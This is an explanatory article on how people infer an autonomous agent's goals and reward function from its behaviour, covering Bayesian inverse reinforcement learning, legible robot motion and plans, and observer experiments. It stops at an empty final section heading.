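# Making an AI agent's decisions legible: how observers learn an agent's reward function from demonstrations

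## Who has to understand an agent's decisions, and the terms needed

An autonomous agent is a system, such as a robot, an automated car or a software assistant, that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. The people around it rarely have access to its program, and most could not read it anyway, so they infer the agent's goal from what it does. Legibility is how easily they can do this. Researchers in robotics and in explainable AI, the study of how to make automated decisions understandable to people, have looked for ways to make agents more legible. Some treat the problem as teaching. They select examples of the agent's behaviour from which a person can learn what the agent maximises and then predict the rest of its behaviour.

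### The people who watch, and what they need

In *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Lee (2024) imagines an engineer who has to certify that a delivery robot can cope with every terrain it might meet and will strike the right balance between speed and safety there. The engineer can test the robot on only some terrains and has to predict how it will behave on the rest. If the prediction is wrong, the robot goes into service too early.

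Delivery robots from Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics each shattered a Chicago bus shelter within a week in March 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. Coco replied that none of its robots had hit such a structure before in more than a million miles of deliveries. That record doesn't show how a robot will handle the next unfamiliar obstacle. Neither company had given a cause, though, and a certifier needs to know more than an agent's goals, because a robot whose sensors miss a sheet of glass will hit it whatever its priorities are.

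A passenger needs less detail and mainly wants to stay calm. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, describe a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn. It brakes suddenly and merges behind another car, because speeding up to merge in front would be unsafe. A passenger who knows that this car puts safety far above efficiency can anticipate the braking. Otherwise it may frighten them, although nothing has gone wrong. Huang and colleagues ask only that the passenger have a qualitative sense of the trade-offs the car makes, which doesn't require writing down an equation or scoring the car's actions.

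Other drivers need to understand an automated car's decisions so they can coordinate with it. A driver in the next lane has a few seconds to judge whether the car slightly ahead is about to squeeze into an already crowded lane, and a wrong guess can end in a collision. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Barry Brown, who researches automated cars, points out that people drive slowly or quickly to show their intentions and that computers struggle with such signals. Brown is concerned with cars that fail to understand people, but people presumably have trouble understanding the cars too, since a car that doesn't use speed as people do gives other drivers little information about what it intends.

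Delivery robots cause the same problem on pavements. In MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, a councillor in Glendale, California, recalls a "stand-off" between a delivery robot and an elderly person, and a Chicago resident who is petitioning against the robots cites reports of erratic behaviour at crosswalks. These complaints come from critics, and the operators say their machines are safe. But one would expect a stand-off when neither the pedestrian nor the robot can predict what the other will do.

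The new owner of a robot vacuum has more time and less to lose. Her question, also from Lee, is how much clutter it takes for the vacuum to avoid an area because it might get stuck. The answer depends on how the vacuum trades off cleaning against that risk, and it tells her how much of the floor to clear. If she gets it wrong, she tidies unnecessarily or comes home to a dirty room.

*IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, lists five groups who need to understand these systems: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Investigators and lawyers mostly examine something that has already happened, whereas the engineer, the passenger, the driver and the vacuum owner want to predict correctly what the agent will do in situations they have not seen.

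### Legibility, predictability and transparency

The driver in the next lane infers the car's goal from its behaviour, concluding that it is going to merge because it is slowing beside a gap. The well-informed passenger knows that the car has to merge and is cautious, and so predicts that it will brake. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, took these two kinds of inference, from behaviour to goal and from goal to behaviour, from psychology and illustrated them with coffee. Someone who sees a colleague pour beans into a grinder infers that she is making coffee, while an observer who already knows she wants coffee expects her to do this.

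Each inference has its own property of motion. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. In an unambiguous scene, motion with one property also has the other, but in other scenes the two can differ. Dragan and Srinivasa illustrate the difference with handwriting. People write carefully in a note that someone else has to read and fall back on habit in a diary. The careful note is legible, while the diary is predictable because a friend who opened it would expect the habitual handwriting. Dragan and Srinivasa also express legibility as a quantity that a robot can maximise as it moves.

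Legibility and predictability also have a wider use, in which the observer infers the agent's whole set of priorities, including its current goal. Legibility in this sense is how easily an observer can work out an agent's priorities from its behaviour. Predictability is how well the behaviour matches what the observer expects once she knows the goal or the priorities. For transparency, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts an older definition, "the understandability and predictability of the system". It also warns that people will find it harder to keep an accurate mental picture of systems that go on learning, because the systems change after people have formed the picture.

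Papers define these terms differently, so anyone comparing results across them has to check the definitions first. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of this vocabulary, groups legibility and transparency together as properties of the goal. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) keeps "legibility" for revealing the objective but narrows "predictability" to foreseeing how a behaviour already under way will end. It calls behaviour that meets the observer's expectations for a task "explicable", which is close to what Dragan and Srinivasa mean by "predictable".

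### A model of the agent and its world

To make any of this exact, researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of:

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action in a state;
- a reward function, which attaches a number to each step;
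- a starting state, or a probability for each possible one;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant. A delivery robot's state, for example, has to include both its square and whether it is carrying its package, because carrying the package may change the right move from that square.

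A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state. An optimal policy is one that collects the largest total reward the environment allows. The reward function is the scoring rule behind that total, and both Lee and Huang's group write it as a weighted sum of features:

reward for a step = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The features are the quantities the reward depends on, and the weights set how much each feature matters and whether it raises or lowers the reward. For example, a car's features might measure its efficiency and its distance from other cars. An aggressive car is one whose weights favour efficiency over distance.

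Huang and colleagues point out that writing a reward function as a weighted sum of features loses no generality, since a feature can be as complicated as one likes. This generality is less helpful for teaching people, because a person has to recognise the features. Lee says that he designed his methods for reward functions that divide cleanly into separate, meaningful features. Huang and colleagues and Lee also assume that the observer already knows which features matter and lacks only the weights. An engineer may well know this, but a pedestrian who has never thought about a robot's battery does not.

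The engineer's problem involved terrains the robot had not encountered, so a single MDP cannot cover it. Lee defines a domain as a family of MDPs that share a reward function, a set of actions and a discount factor but differ in their states, transitions and starting points. For example, different street layouts for the same delivery robot form a domain. Each layout needs its own policy, but the reward weights are the same in all of them, so whatever an observer learns about the weights from one layout applies to the others.

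A demonstration is one complete run of the agent's behaviour in one such environment. The observer has to see the surroundings as well as the route, because they can learn little from a robot swinging out to the left if they can't see the mud on the right.

### The delivery robot

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) explains its method with a robot that carries a package across a grid to a destination. The robot's reward depends on three features: crossing mud, recharging the battery and taking an action, such as a step to the next square. Their weights are in the ratio −3 to +3.5 to −1. Only the ratio matters, because doubling every weight doubles every route's total reward and doesn't change which route is best.

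Suppose the straight route takes six actions and crosses one patch of mud, there is no recharging station nearby, and rewards do not shrink with time. Going around the mud adds two actions on one street and four on another.

| Street | Route | Actions | Mud patches crossed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way round | Straight | 6 | 1 | −6 − 3 = −9 |
| Short way round | Detour | 8 | 0 | −8 |
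| Long way round | Straight | 6 | 1 | −6 − 3 = −9 |
| Long way round | Detour | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The robot takes the two-action detour, which is better by one point, but not the four-action detour, which is worse by one point. The choice depends only on whether the extra actions lose more than 3 points, because the length of the straight route enters both sums. A three-action detour would be a tie, but it cannot occur on a grid where the robot moves one square up, down or sideways, because any two routes between the same squares differ by an even number of steps.

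Lee and his co-authors place two mud patches in the environment with the long detour. Their result holds only if the straight route crosses only one of them. A route through both would lose 6 points, so the robot would do better to walk the four extra steps of the detour.

The recharging weight works the same way with the sign reversed. A station two actions out of the way brings a net gain of 1.5, and a station four actions out of the way brings a net loss of 0.5, so the robot visits the first and passes by the second.

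### Reading the reward from the behaviour

An observer who does not know the weights has to run this arithmetic backwards. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the form of the inference:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The last term, the prior, is the probability the observer assigned to a reward function before seeing any behaviour. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability of the behaviour if the agent had that reward function. The observer's new belief is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the candidate reward functions add up to 1. The formula leaves out this rescaling, so it uses ∝ ("proportional to") instead of an equals sign.

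An observer knows that each action has a reward of −1 and considers three equally probable weights for mud: −1, −3 and −6. She assumes that the robot chooses the better of two routes, straight through the mud or around it, nine times in ten. First she sees the robot take a detour that adds two actions. Going straight would have been better with a mud weight of −1, so the likelihood of the detour is 0.1 under that weight and 0.9 under the other two. Then she sees the robot go straight where the detour would have added four actions. The detour would have been better with a weight of −6, so the likelihood of going straight is 0.1 under that weight and 0.9 under the other two.

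| Mud weight | At the start | After the detour | After the straight run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33% | 5% | 9% |
| −3 | 33% | 47% | 82% |
| −6 | 33% | 47% | 9% |

She learns from the first run that the penalty for mud is large, and from the second that it is not very large. She needs both runs, because the detour does not distinguish −3 from −6 and the straight run does not distinguish −3 from −1. Some behaviour gives an observer no information. A car alone on a highway keeps its lane and drives at the speed limit whether it is cautious or aggressive, as Huang and colleagues note, so the likelihoods are equal and the observer's belief does not change. An observer can also use the rule to infer a single goal instead of a whole reward function. Dragan and Srinivasa use it this way to calculate which object a robot's hand is probably reaching for.

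Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) performs this inference with an algorithm. It recovers a reward function that would account for observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL's strict form, the likelihood is 1 for exactly optimal behaviour and 0 for everything else, so a demonstration constrains the weights by ruling out any candidate under which it would not be optimal. The two runs above would then leave −3 as the only candidate.

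Engineers have mostly used IRL to let machines infer what people want. Huang and colleagues reversed the roles, so that a person infers the robot's reward function from its behaviour, and Lee's work does the same. This reversal makes sense only if people draw inferences roughly as IRL does. Lee cites cognitive science research indicating that people often treat one another as at least approximately maximising a reward, and infer that reward from what they see. The approximation matters because a person can hardly tell an optimal route from one that is very slightly worse.

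## How an agent can make its current goal clear while it acts

A robot arm reaches for the bottle on the right of a pair. If the hand moves straight towards it, a person watching may not know which bottle it is going for until it has almost arrived, because a reach for the left bottle could start in nearly the same way. If the hand swings out to the right first, she can tell sooner. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, used cases like this to argue against the common view that motion becomes legible by being predictable. They also modelled how an observer infers a goal from an action and an action from a goal, so that a robot can calculate how clear a movement will be before making it.

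### The observer's guess as a calculation

The model starts from a cost function, C, which assigns each path a number. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so an efficient robot takes the path with the lowest cost. In the simplest case, the cost of a path is its length. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use the sum of squared speeds along the path, which is lowest for a smooth movement straight to the goal. C represents the cost the observer expects the robot to minimize, regardless of how much energy its motors use. Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as exp(−C), which falls towards 0 as the cost rises.

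For legibility, suppose the observer has seen the hand move from its starting point S to a point Q and has a list of possible goals. Let V_G(Q) be the cost of the cheapest path from Q to a goal G. Then

excess cost for G = C(S to Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)

This is how much more the whole movement will cost than the best possible movement to G, if the robot finishes it as cheaply as it can from Q. The probability of each goal follows from Bayes' rule:

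P(G | movement so far) ∝ exp(−excess cost for G) × P(G)

The exponential comes from assuming that people expect low-cost paths but would not be astonished by a slightly higher-cost one. Each extra unit of cost therefore divides a path's probability by about 2.7 but never reduces it to zero. An exact likelihood would add up all the ways the robot might finish the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa use only the lowest-cost one, an approximation that works best when the cost function is quadratic.

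Suppose the observer at first thinks goals A and B are equally likely. The robot is heading for A and can start in either of two ways.

| Start of the movement | Excess cost towards A | Excess cost towards B | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Exaggerated | 1 | 4 | 0.95 |

For the direct start, the two exponentials are 1 and 0.37, so the observer's confidence that the goal is A is 1 divided by 1.37, or 0.73. For the exaggerated start, they are 0.37 and 0.02, which gives 0.95. The exaggerated start is a worse way to reach A but a much worse way to reach B, and the observer's confidence depends on the gap between the two. To gain that confidence, the robot makes a movement that is one unit less efficient than necessary.

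A movement that becomes clear only at the end is little use to someone who has to react to it. The legibility score therefore averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement and gives the early part more weight:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | movement up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

A simple choice for the weight f(t) is the time remaining. For a movement checked at three moments, the weights could be 3, 2 and 1. If P(A) is 0.73 at the first check and 0.95 at the other two, the score is 0.84. If P(A) is 0.73 at the first two checks and 0.95 at the last, the score is 0.77.

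*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to describe the conflict between predictability and legibility. Predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal), while legible motion maximises P(goal | motion). One movement can do both if it would be very unlikely under any other goal. For example, a robot driving towards one end of a corridor does both, because a robot heading for the other end wouldn't drive that way. But if the goal is one of two bottles side by side, much of the best path to one is also a good path to the other, so the robot has to give up some predictability to make its goal clear early.

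### Finding a clear path, and knowing when to stop

To find a path that scores well, Dragan and Srinivasa represent the movement as a series of points and start with the most predictable path. They calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which a small shift of each point would raise the score fastest, move the points a little in that direction, and repeat. Each shift spreads along the rest of the path, which keeps the movement smooth. When there are two goals, the path gradually curves outward on the side away from the wrong one. Animators have long exaggerated movements in this way. Dragan emphasises in her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, that the robot's exaggeration emerged from the mathematics without anyone programming it.

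The path needs to bow further when the goals are close together. When three goals are in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the predictable path, because bowing to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal. The method can also take the hand closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, if passing there helps the observer tell the goals apart. Like other gradient-based methods, it can get stuck on a path that is better than any similar path but not the best one available.

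A more serious problem is that the exaggeration may never stop. The cost of the movement so far adds equally to the excess cost of every goal, so it cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. For example, excess costs of 101 and 104 give the same P(A) of 0.95 as excess costs of 1 and 4. Dragan and Srinivasa show that with two goals and their squared-speed cost, pushing the path further away from the wrong goal raises the score without limit. A real observer would at some point decide that the robot had broken down or was doing something else. The model can't represent that conclusion, because it divides all the probability among the goals on the list.

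*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) dealt with this by capping the cost. The robot looks for the most legible path among those with C(path) ≤ β, where β is the limit. Dragan and Srinivasa call this set the trust region because it is where they trust their model of the observer. The cap doesn't correct the model, and the theory doesn't supply a value for β, so researchers have to set it by watching how people respond.

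### Tests with novice observers

Dragan and Srinivasa first checked whether people's judgements agree with the two scores. They recruited 432 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a moving point, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a man or woman with the head cropped out so that viewers couldn't follow the eyes. Each character had two paths, one that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility.

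Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well each video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher on average. Other participants watched a single video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored higher the earlier they stopped, and zero if they were wrong. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with an expected 2.5 for random guesses at random moments. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation in the answers. For HERB, at least, the two paths were similar to begin with, with calculated legibility scores of 0.67 and 0.63.

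HERB was also the exception on predictability, because its legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as its predictable one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and each described a different path and gave a different reason. One person thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The straight-line cost function was evidently wrong for HERB, and no single replacement would have suited all five. Dragan and Srinivasa have also tried to teach observers what to expect by familiarising them with a robot's motion. They report that this helps with the simple cost function but has severe limitations, especially when the motion is less natural.

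A second experiment varied the cost limit, β. Each of the 297 participants with usable data watched the point follow one of seven paths, ranging from the fully predictable one to one with a limit of 320. The limit explained about 20% of the variation, a much larger effect than the choice of path had in the first experiment. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one, and average legibility peaked at a limit of 40. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected legibility to fall significantly at higher limits, but it did not.

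They suspected the measure because most people stopped the video of the most exaggerated path almost at once, so their answers gave no information about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people watched exactly half of a movement before answering. Confidence in the right goal was higher at a limit of 40 than at either 0 or 320, and people who saw the path with a limit of 320 were much more inclined to believe that the robot was going for neither object. These results support the trust region, although the evidence that confidence fell is weaker than the evidence for the "neither" answers. The paper gives a p-value of 0.45 for the comparison between 40 and 320, which would not be significant, but this is probably a misprint because it doesn't fit the other statistics reported.

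The people in these experiments only watched videos and guessed the robot's goal. Dragan's thesis also covers an experiment in which people worked with a robot in a shared space. She concludes that legible motion made the collaboration more effective and fluent than predictable motion did. Predictable motion did better than purely functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without hitting anything, and this was the larger of the two improvements. Designers would therefore do well to make a robot's motion predictable before adding exaggeration.

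### When a curved path is harder to read

Some experiments have not favoured curved motion. *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier study in which straight movements expressed intent better than curved ones. It also cites a comparison by Christopher Bodden and colleagues in which simple and straight movements could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how human-like the robot was.

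Kebüde and colleagues first studied how people reach for objects. Fourteen participants reached for one of two bottles, with an experimenter who ignored them and with one who watched, in either order. When the experimenter watched, they had to make their choice as clear as possible through movement alone. Their reaches then took longer, 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650, and they opened their hands fully earlier in the reach. Many changed their grip, for instance taking a bottle from the top instead of the side. Few visibly exaggerated the path of their reach, and those who did mostly did so when one bottle was in the way of the other.

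The team built these cues into a simulated robot arm. Thirty people watched 96 videos, covering every combination of the four cues, and stopped each one when they were sure of the target. The score was the fraction of the video they had needed, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower is better. The score averaged 0.53 without any cues. Exaggeration alone made it worse, at 0.63. Exaggeration with a changed grip lowered it to 0.49, and all four cues together gave the best result, 0.44.

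Kebüde and colleagues modelled the exaggerated paths on the movements of one participant from the first experiment, not on Dragan and Srinivasa's optimisation, so this result doesn't refute that method. They suspect that the camera angle also affected the result. Everyone saw the arm from across the table on a flat screen, where depth is hard to judge, and the arm always exaggerated its movements sideways.

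Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, had already included the observer's position in the calculation. The original model assumes that the observer knows exactly where the hand is at every moment. But someone sitting beside the robot, roughly in line with the two bottles, can hardly see a sideways swing. The method therefore projects the path and the goals onto the observer's two-dimensional view and measures cost there. From the side, the farther bottle appears higher in the image, so the robot can indicate it most clearly by raising its hand.

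The same paper covers movement behind a screen. While the robot is out of sight, changing its path cannot change what the observer infers, so the optimised path is exaggerated where the observer can see it and straight where it is hidden. If the screen has a gap, it helps for the robot to pass where it can be seen through the gap. In a test with 94 people, a moving point's goal was significantly easier to infer when its path made it visible at such a gap than when the path was planned as if the screen were not there.

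The viewpoint correction also worked, though the results were less clear. Among 196 people who watched the moving point from the side, the corrected path scored higher overall, but several thought its goal had changed when the point came down towards the end. With a simulated robot arm, people named the right goal 44% of the time when the path took account of their viewpoint and 20% of the time when it did not. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's main illustration, both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, and the uncorrected path pointed people to the wrong bottle. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that moving the arm differently may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest using the robot's head and torso as well.

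### Legible plans

Agents often make separate decisions, such as which street to take or which part to fetch first, and these can also be more or less legible. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) gives the example of two people assembling a cabinet with drawers. If one collects all the pieces of the frame before starting, her partner can see that she is building the frame, so he can build the drawers.

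When actions have uncertain outcomes, an agent cannot settle on one clear path in advance, so it needs a policy that makes its goal clear in whatever state it reaches. Shuwa Miura and colleagues achieved this by including the observer's changing belief about the goal in the agent's planning problem. Faria and colleagues developed a simpler method, the policy-legible MDP. They replace the ordinary reward for an action with the probability that an observer who saw only that action, in that state, would assign to the true objective. The agent then plans to collect as much of this legible reward as possible.

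Suppose an agent is going for a gold apple and there is also a red one. An efficient agent would step right with probability 0.8 if it wanted the gold apple and 0.6 if it wanted the red one. It would step up with probability 0.2 for gold and 0.05 for red. Stepping right is more efficient, but it earns a legible reward of only 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.57. Stepping up earns 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05), or 0.8. An agent considering only this step would go up, sacrificing efficiency for clarity as the robot arm does when it swings wide.

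*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) shows how to get legible plans without writing a special planner. The method works on problems written in PDDL, a standard language that describes each action by what must be true before it and what it changes. For each candidate goal, the method divides the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. A ratio of 1 means those actions fit the goal perfectly, and lower ratios make the goal less probable. An existing planner generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. The program then scores each plan's legibility after every step, averages those scores, subtracts a penalty for length and picks the plan with the highest result.

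Persiani and Hellström tried this on nine standard planning problems with four candidate goals each. These are some of their results for an observer who sees every action, as multiples of the values for the shortest plan:

| Problem | Legibility, no length penalty | Length, no length penalty | Legibility, mild penalty | Length, mild penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
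| Blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a length penalty, the plans for stacking blocks grew to six times the necessary length, because the agent could keep raising its score by going in loops. The penalty serves the same purpose here as the trust region. In the intrusion problem, legibility could not improve. The calculated gains may not carry over to people, since no human observer took part.

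Persiani and Hellström add that an observer judges a plan by what she believes about the agent's situation, and those beliefs may be wrong. They describe a rescue robot whose commander follows it on a map that doesn't show obstacles. To make its goal clear to her, the robot has to choose a route that would make sense on her map, even if that means climbing over rubble she doesn't know about.

### Teammates and passers-by

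Faria and colleagues used simulations to test whether legible decisions help a team finish its work. Two agents had to collect six items of food in a set order, and neither could pick up an item alone. The leader knew the order, and the follower had to work it out from the leader's moves. On most of the seven grid sizes, teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps than teams with an efficient one. On the larger grids, the follower identified the next item about 8 to 17 steps sooner when the leader was legible. On two of the smaller grids, the teams performed about equally well, at 38 steps against 39 and 54 against 55.

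The results were different when the prey moved. On the smallest grid, two hunters took about 90 steps to catch seven prey when the leader was legible, compared with 113 when it was efficient. On the two larger grids, the leader's style made no difference to the time. Faria and colleagues suggest that an efficient leader's direct pursuit gives the prey less chance to cluster together, and that this makes up for the leader being harder to follow. In all these simulations, the follower was a program that used Bayesian inference, which is very similar to the observer that the legible leader plans for. People match that observer less closely, so the results provide little evidence about teams of people and agents.

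People who meet a robot in a hallway are moving themselves and may not be paying attention. Goyal and colleagues argue that a pedestrian in this position doesn't much care where the robot is going in the end. She needs to know on which side it will pass. They had 45 people walk up and down a hallway two metres wide, placing stickers at each end, while a wheeled robot drove the other way. Each participant met five versions of the robot:

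- one that made its destination clear;
- one that signalled a passing side chosen at random beforehand;
- one that predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other;
- one that reinforced whichever passing side was emerging from both their movements;
- one that only avoided collisions and made no attempt to signal.

The two versions that adapted to the person did best. Participants rated the competence of these robots at 5.66 and 5.75 on a 9-point scale, compared with 5.05 for the robot that did not signal and 4.62 for the one that made its destination clear. People also changed speed less abruptly with all three passing-side versions than with the other two. Participants complained that the robot that signalled its destination "ignored my location". The clearest way to show a destination in a hallway is to drive straight at it, and the person may be in the way.

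It is less certain that people liked the clarity itself. When asked whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot wanted to go, participants' answers did not differ significantly between the versions. The question may have missed a difference because the robot's destination was obvious every time. But the adaptive versions also accommodated the person's choice of side, and people may have appreciated this more than the signal. The fairest test of signalling by itself is the robot that signalled a random side. People walked more smoothly with it than with the robot that did not signal, but they rated it no more competent.

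Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the cost by a number λ before taking the exponential. When λ is 1, the formula is the same as for the two bottles. When λ is 3, P(A) is 0.73 instead of 0.95 after the exaggerated start, and only 0.58 after the direct start. A distracted observer of the exaggerated movement is therefore about as well informed as an attentive observer of the direct one. In a second experiment with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this benefit.

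A robot can also signal with gestures or lights, but Goyal and colleagues point out that legible motion needs no dedicated signalling equipment. With a light, the robot could announce a turn without taking a detour, but only to people who can see the light and know what it means. Dragan and Srinivasa mention work that applies the mathematics of legible motion to pointing gestures, spoken requests and the flight of small drones.

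### The goal of the moment

All these methods assume that the observer already knows what the agent tries to minimize and has to infer only its goal. Someone who works out early that the robot's arm is reaching for the right-hand bottle has learned nothing about how the robot weighs speed against the risk of a spill, so she is no better at predicting what it will do in another kitchen. To predict that, she needs examples that show how it makes such trade-offs.

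An agent that exaggerates its movements to show its goal can mislead an observer about its priorities. The delivery robot with a mud weight of −3 normally walks straight through a patch of mud if the detour would add four actions. Suppose it takes the detour anyway, to show early which of two doors it is heading for. An observer who infers its priorities from its route will conclude that the penalty for mud is more than 4 points. Although she will be right about the door, she may wrongly predict what the robot does at the next patch of mud.

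## Why explain the reward function rather than single actions or the policy

An observer who wants to predict an agent's behaviour can ask for an explanation of each action, study the policy that produces the actions, or learn the reward function from which the agent derives its policy. Learning the reward function is most useful when she has to predict behaviour in situations she has not been shown. Explaining single actions or the policy often works better for other questions, such as whether a robot is competent or why it has just stopped.

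### A few weights and many decisions

An agent that plans well takes the route with the highest total reward. The environment determines which routes exist and how much of each feature they contain, and the reward function's weights on those features determine which route is best. An observer who can see the environment and knows the weights can therefore work out the route, even on a street where she has never seen the agent.

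An observer who knew the agent's policy could predict its actions without planning, but the policy is far too large to learn. Suppose a delivery robot works on a five-by-five grid with a fixed destination and no recharging station. It can be in any of 25 squares, with or without its package, so the policy for one layout has 50 entries. If each square may or may not be muddy, there are 2²⁵ layouts, or about 34 million, and a list of the robot's actions in all of them has about 1.7 billion entries. The reward function has only two weights, one for mud and one for taking an action.

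Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, says that listing a robot's action in every situation can work in a highly structured place such as a factory, but not in traffic or a crowded hotel lobby. People can also learn by watching, but Huang estimates that a passenger might need hours or even days with an automated car to develop an intuitive sense of how it drives. Until then, she may fail to take control when she should, or grab the wheel when the car is doing something unexpected but safe.

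The comparison with a full list is a little unfair, because people summarise what they see. Someone who watches the delivery robot might form the rule that it goes two steps out of its way to avoid mud but not four. This rule is as short as the reward function and usually right, but it fails when a situation includes something it leaves out. Suppose the four-step detour passes a recharging station, which is worth 3.5 points. The straight route earns −9, but the detour now earns −10 + 3.5, or −6.5, so the robot takes it. An observer who relies on the rule predicts the straight route, while one who knows that mud and recharging each matter about as much as three or four steps predicts the detour, even if she has never seen mud and a station on the same street.

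She doesn't need the exact weights for this. With one patch of mud on a grid, where detours can add two or four steps but not three, any mud weight between −2 and −4 leads to the same choices as the true weight of −3. A rough estimate is less reliable when there is more mud. Three patches cost the robot 9 points, so it will take eight extra steps to avoid them. An observer who puts the weight at −2.5 thinks they cost only 7.5 points and expects the robot to go straight through.

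Even then, the two routes differ by only one point for the robot. Small errors in the weights change a prediction only when two routes are nearly equal for the agent. This is a good reason to settle for a qualitative sense of the trade-offs, which is what Huang and colleagues ask of a passenger. However, a small difference for the agent may matter a lot to a person standing on one of the routes.

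### How people infer what others want

People already explain behaviour by what the agent wants, which makes a reward function much easier to teach. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals from actions by assuming that agents plan more or less rationally. Their models use Bayes' rule and, like the model behind legible motion, make an action exponentially less probable the more it adds to the cost of reaching the goal.

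The number β measures how reliably the agent takes the best action. An action that yields one unit less reward than the best one is about 14% as probable as it when β is 2, and about 61% as probable when β is 0.5.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a circle, which they were told was an intelligent alien, move through a maze with three lettered goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Every maze had a wall, and some walls had a gap. When the alien walked around a wall with a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to. When the wall was solid, the same path did not make that goal seem less likely. People were evidently comparing the alien's path with the one it would have taken to a different goal.

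In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and then rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach a goal by one or more routes and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the alien had gone out of its way to pass through the same spot on every earlier route, people expected it to go there again. If the wall explained the bend in its routes, they expected it to go directly to the goal.

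Baker and his co-authors compared people's average ratings with the predictions of four models. Three of the models differ in the kind of goal they allow, and the fourth is a simple rule that considers only the alien's latest movement. These are the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Model | Goal at this moment | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
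| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because an alien's latest step usually points towards its goal. It did worse when only the whole path made the goal clear. It was much worse than the best model at predicting a route from a new start, which is the task most like anticipating what a robot will do. The results support inverse planning in general more than any one version of it, since the best model changed with the task.

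The evidence has limits as a basis for teaching reward functions. The participants came from one university's subject pool, and good fits to average ratings do not show that each person reasons this way. Participants inferred which places an alien wanted to reach, whereas the observer of a delivery robot has to infer how heavily its reward function penalizes mud. The third experiment changed the starting point but not the maze. An earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), used the same kind of model to predict an agent's actions when the constraints of its environment change. Baker and colleagues also cite studies in which infants aged six to twelve months expected an agent to take the most efficient way to the same goal after its surroundings had changed.

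Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues address priorities more directly with their "naive utility calculus". They propose that ordinary people assume others weigh an action's rewards against its costs and choose the action with the best balance. If a woman walks past one café to reach another two streets away, an observer can infer that she prefers the second by enough to justify the extra walk. Similarly, an observer can infer from a two-action detour that crossing mud is worse for the robot than taking two more actions. Jara-Ettinger's group has found signs of this reasoning in children by about the age of five. These findings don't show that adults can infer several weights at once from a robot's behaviour.

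### Explaining one action at a time

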